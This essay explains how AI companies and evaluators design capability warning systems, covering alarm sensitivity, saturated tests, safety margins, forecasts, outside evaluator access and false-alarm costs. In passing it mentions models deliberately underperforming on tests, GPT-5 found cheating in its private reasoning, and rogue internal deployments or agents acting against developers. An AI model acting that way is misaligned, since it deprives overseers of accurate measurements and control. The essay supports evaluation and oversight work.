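Here, an alarm is any result that leads to a fuller assessment, such as a large rise in a model's score on a hacking test. A warning system's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm, and its specificity is the share of harmless models that don't. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on systems that watch a model's output as it writes, covers the two corresponding errors, missed detections and false alarms. Making an alarm easier to set off reduces missed detections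 but increases false alarms.

Let *q* be the chance that a model is dangerous before testing, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is dangerous although no alarm sounded:

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)c}$$

The chance that a model is dangerous despite setting off no alarm is the number of dangerous models the detector misses divided by the number of all models that set off no alarm. For example, if each of 1,000 models has a 20% chance of being dangerous and the detector has a specificity of 80%, then about 200 models are dangerous, and about 640 of the 800 harmless ones set off no alarm.

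| Sensitivity | Dangerous models missed | Chance of danger after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 3% |
| 60% | 80 | 11% |
| 30% | 140 | 18% |
| 20% | 160 | 20% |

If saturation cuts a test's sensitivity from 90% to 30%, the absence of an alarm barely lowers the original 20% probability that the model is dangerous. At a sensitivity of 20%, dangerous and harmless models set off the alarm equally often, so the result is worthless. In each case, the company sees only that no alarm sounded.

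Whether 3% is low enough depends on the stakes. If an unnecessary assessment costs *F* and missing a danger costs *M*, a fuller assessment that would catch the danger is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above

$$\frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, this limit is about 4.8%. The company could then accept the 3% in the first row, but it would need a fuller assessment for the 18% in the third row, even though no alarm had sounded.

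Nobody knows precisely how sensitive real safety tests are, because evaluators have few confirmed dangerous models to try them on. One rough check is to run a test on a model already known to have the ability it measures. Many cyber tests did badly on this check in 2026 because they barely distinguished Claude Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

### Counting a saturated test as no evidence

Evaluators should treat a saturated test as if they had never run it, and keep the probability they started with. They then need other evidence, which may be weak, like Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", which is the same mistake as reading a saturated test as good news.

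METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the company's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. So ordinary use can provide evidence after tests no longer do, and a company could reasonably object to a rule that ignored this evidence. But it comes only after release, and there is much less of it for a model that only the company's staff use.

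The rule also forces companies to keep funding harder tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second Risk Report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by then. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

### Acting on the upper end of an interval

METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that included the company's threshold of 2. A company would wait if it went by the central estimate, but act now if it went by the upper end.

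The choice already mattered in August, when Anthropic publicly put the speedup from AI below 2 but privately considered a higher figure plausible, though less likely than a lower one. A rule based on the upper end of its estimate would have required it to act then. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private document to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

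This rule causes many false alarms when measurements are poor. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran to at least 60 hours, so an alarm set at 40 hours would have sounded even if the true figure was 12. If a test is noisy enough, every model sets off the alarm, and the alarm gives no information. The rule usefully encourages companies to test more, because more testing narrows the interval. But companies can also narrow it by leaving out sources of error. METR's intervals, for example, leave out errors in the human task times. A policy must therefore specify which errors the interval has to include.

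### Setting the alarm below the danger level

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) tells companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Evaluators must also work to bring out the model's abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it would.

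Suppose a 100-hour time horizon would be dangerous and the next test is six months away. At the pace found by Kinniment and colleagues, new training and tools could lengthen the horizon 3.2-fold by then. If a better harness could add another factor of 1.5, and the measurement could be too low by the same factor, the alarm should sound at

$$\frac{100}{3.2 \times 1.5 \times 1.5} \approx 14 \text{ hours}$$

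If the measurement and the harness turn out to be fine, the horizon won't reach 100 hours for about ten months, so the company may take expensive precautions long before it needs them.

Multiplying the factors also assumes everything goes wrong at once. If the harness and measurement errors are independent and could go either way, a combined factor of about 1.8 is more reasonable than 2.25, and the alarm rises to about 18 hours. The danger level is itself a guess. A margin is easier to defend if the company publishes each factor and checks it against the errors in its past assessments.

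### Comparing with the last full assessment

A series of modest updates can double the horizon without any one of them standing out. The European Commission's code limits this drift by requiring that the earlier model in a "similarly safe" comparison either had a full assessment or was on the market before July 2025. The exception for older models matters less every month, because few new leading models are as weak as those.

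To make the comparison, the company has to keep old models running so that it can try them on new tests. A fair comparison would also use the same harness for both models, but harnesses improve, and an old one can hide a new model's advance, as CORE-Agent did with Opus 4.5. To judge risk, it is more useful to compare what evaluators found at the last full assessment with what the new model can do with today's best tools. This combines gains from the model with gains from the tools, but both add to the danger.

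### Publishing forecasts before testing

A company that publishes its forecast before running a test can't easily explain away a surprising result. A result above the forecast may mean that progress has sped up, while one below it may mean that the test has saturated, the harness is faulty or the model is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators should investigate surprisingly low results as well as high ones, even though only the high ones look dangerous.

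The EU code already requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares forecasting methods by how well they would have predicted known results, then fits S-shaped curves to the scores of leading models.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut for minor versions. Researchers would use earlier studies to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, the help a model gives people in causing harm. They would then predict a new version's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when predicted uplift passed a set level. This would save months, but if the benchmarks had saturated, the method would predict no change even for an update that greatly increased uplift, and the spot checks would have to catch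 it.

Forecasts can also fail when training methods change. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used criteria published in advance to study 466 training runs of a simple system that masters a task suddenly, long after it has memorized the examples. Alarms based on a single signal failed because they also sounded in similar-looking runs where the ability didn't appear. Adding more context reduced the false alarms, but the added signals stopped working when the researchers changed the training in ways that shifted the timing about 100-fold. In a blind test on language models, the method did correctly predict when a particular internal mechanism would form.

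Human forecasters also have trouble predicting such changes. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

Even good forecasts sometimes miss. If a company publishes 80% ranges for five independent measures, at least one result will fall outside its range in 67% of releases. With 95% ranges, the figure is 23%. A company could avoid misses by publishing uselessly wide ranges, so someone has to score the forecasts for precision as well as accuracy. Forecasts can also help competitors, and Anthropic had METR remove forecast details from its assessment.

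### Using measures that fail for different reasons

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls to 10%. If a second test of the same quality doesn't flag it either, the chance falls to 4.7%, provided the two tests make independent errors. If they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 10%.

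*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining measures because each can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, a company could track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how many defects people find in its work. A rise in both would be a serious concern.

Benchmark data give this approach some support. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them about economic work. With the linear methods that fit the data best, several separate factors predicted scores on the economic benchmarks better than one general index did, but the general index predicted them better with methods based on decision trees.

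More tests also produce more false alarms. If either of the two independent tests can trigger an assessment, 19% of harmless models will trigger one, compared with 10% for a single test. Independent tests are also hard to find. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) calls for a portfolio of measures, but found that most of the substantive measurements in the public record it audited came from a single program. Tests that share a harness or a token limit can all miss the same ability.

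### Retesting on a schedule

A released model can become more dangerous without a new version, because people build better tools for it or discover new ways to use it. Tests on fixed dates can catch this, but if they are six months apart, a change at a random time goes undetected for three months on average, even if the tests never miss.

Under the European Commission's code, companies must update their reports on their most capable public models at least every six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took a similar approach to internal models at four companies, examining them during a fixed period instead of waiting for a release. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

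Safeguards need scheduled checks too. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

Repeated reports on an unchanged model can take safety staff away from more useful work. The EU code therefore makes an exception when a model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. But a company can't always tell that nothing has changed, especially when outsiders are building the tools. A short retest with the best public harness would be a reasonable compromise.

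### Giving outside evaluators access

Outside evaluators can question assumptions that a company's own staff share. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these evaluators often get limited time, information and access to models. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about the same as the time between monthly releases. It also calls for access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

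Better access can make a test more sensitive. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's private reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But deeper access creates a security risk because more people can leak trade secrets or details useful to attackers.

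A bigger problem is that evaluators still depend on the companies' cooperation. In METR's exercise with four companies, each company could withdraw without the public knowing and could redact its own non-public information. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor especially relevant. In its later study of Anthropic, METR said that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

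In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish their conclusions and as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own view of the risk and spot evaluators who are too friendly to the company. Where publication is too risky, giving a second evaluator the unredacted evidence would be better than relying on a single evaluator.

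### What false alarms cost

Most of these choices make alarms more frequent. With a specificity of 80%, a company that releases 12 harmless models a year would expect 2.4 false alarms. If each alarm delayed a release by two weeks, customers would wait about five weeks a year for useful products. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when the new model would help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

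When real danger is rare, most alarms are false. If only 2% of models are dangerous, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity raises about 11 false alarms for every true one. Staff who keep investigating harmless models may stop taking alarms seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. If they do, the system as a whole catches fewer dangerous models, even though the tests are as good as before.

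Frequent false alarms also create pressure to loosen the thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He wants companies to honor the threshold even then. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that criteria fixed in advance keep companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. Some thresholds are badly chosen, but a company can correct one without excusing the current model if it applies the new threshold only to later models and publishes its reasons.

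A second test can remove many false alarms. Suppose a quick test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity decides which models get a slower one, and the slower test is right 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. If their errors are independent, both tests will flag only 2% of harmless models. But the combined sensitivity falls to 81%, so the system misses nearly one dangerous model in five. Lowering the quick test's alarm threshold would catch more of them but require more slow tests. This is usually worthwhile if an alarm on the quick test only leads to more testing, rather than blocking the release.

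### Does slow adoption leave time to respond?

Some researchers think a missed warning would rarely be disastrous, because new technology takes years to spread. Companies have to reorganize their work and build trust before a more capable model changes much. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such obstacles could reduce the effect of automated AI research. They also acknowledge that fast progress could push governments into hasty or overly broad restrictions. On this view, it is better to watch how people use AI and respond to problems as they appear than to delay products over uncertain test results.

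The argument from slow adoption is fairly strong for effects on jobs, where the evidence on developers' output shows how many things can hold back even a capable model. It is much weaker for misuse, since a single criminal group can use a model on the day of its release. Small rogue deployments inside AI companies wouldn't need wide adoption either. METR considered them plausible, though it didn't think agents could make them hard to shut down. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to set less sensitive alarms for some risks, but not for cyberattacks or for agents acting against their developers' wishes.

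### An invented point release

Imagine that a company wants to release version 8.4 of its model, one month after 8.3. The last version to have a full assessment was 8.0, and company policy requires another when the time horizon has doubled. These are the results:

| Check | Result | Does it prompt action? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline coding test | 94.1%, up 0.1 points, on a saturated test | No, but it isn't reassuring either |
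| General capability index | Up 1 point; forecast was 0 to 3 | No |
| Time horizon compared with 8.3 | 1.2 times as long | No |
| Time horizon compared with 8.0 | 2.2 times as long | Yes, a full assessment |
| Simulated network attack | 3 successes in 20 attempts; alarm set at 30% | Yes, more attempts |
| Planning biology experiments | 41%; forecast was 50% to 60% | Yes, an investigation |
| Staff use | No change after one week | No |
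| Outside evaluators | Nothing alarming after one week | No, but they need more time |
| Scheduled retest | Due in two months | No |

The model succeeded in only 3 of 20 attacks (15%), but with so few attempts the 95% interval reaches 38%, above the alarm level. The company runs 100 more attempts, and nine succeed. That makes 12 successes in 120 attempts and lowers the top of the interval to about 17%, so the company can drop this alarm. The low biology score came from a harness that cut off long answers. After the harness is repaired, the model scores 56%, as forecast.

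The full assessment still has to go ahead, even though 8.4 is only slightly better than 8.3. The company delays the release and gives the outside evaluators their 20 business days. It should also limit what staff do with the model in the meantime, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company too.

If the company had looked only at the headline score, the index and the comparison with 8.3, it would have released the model immediately. But even the full set of checks could miss a new skill that none of the tests measures. The company might discover that skill only from how people use the model, or at the next scheduled retest if evaluators had added the right test by then.
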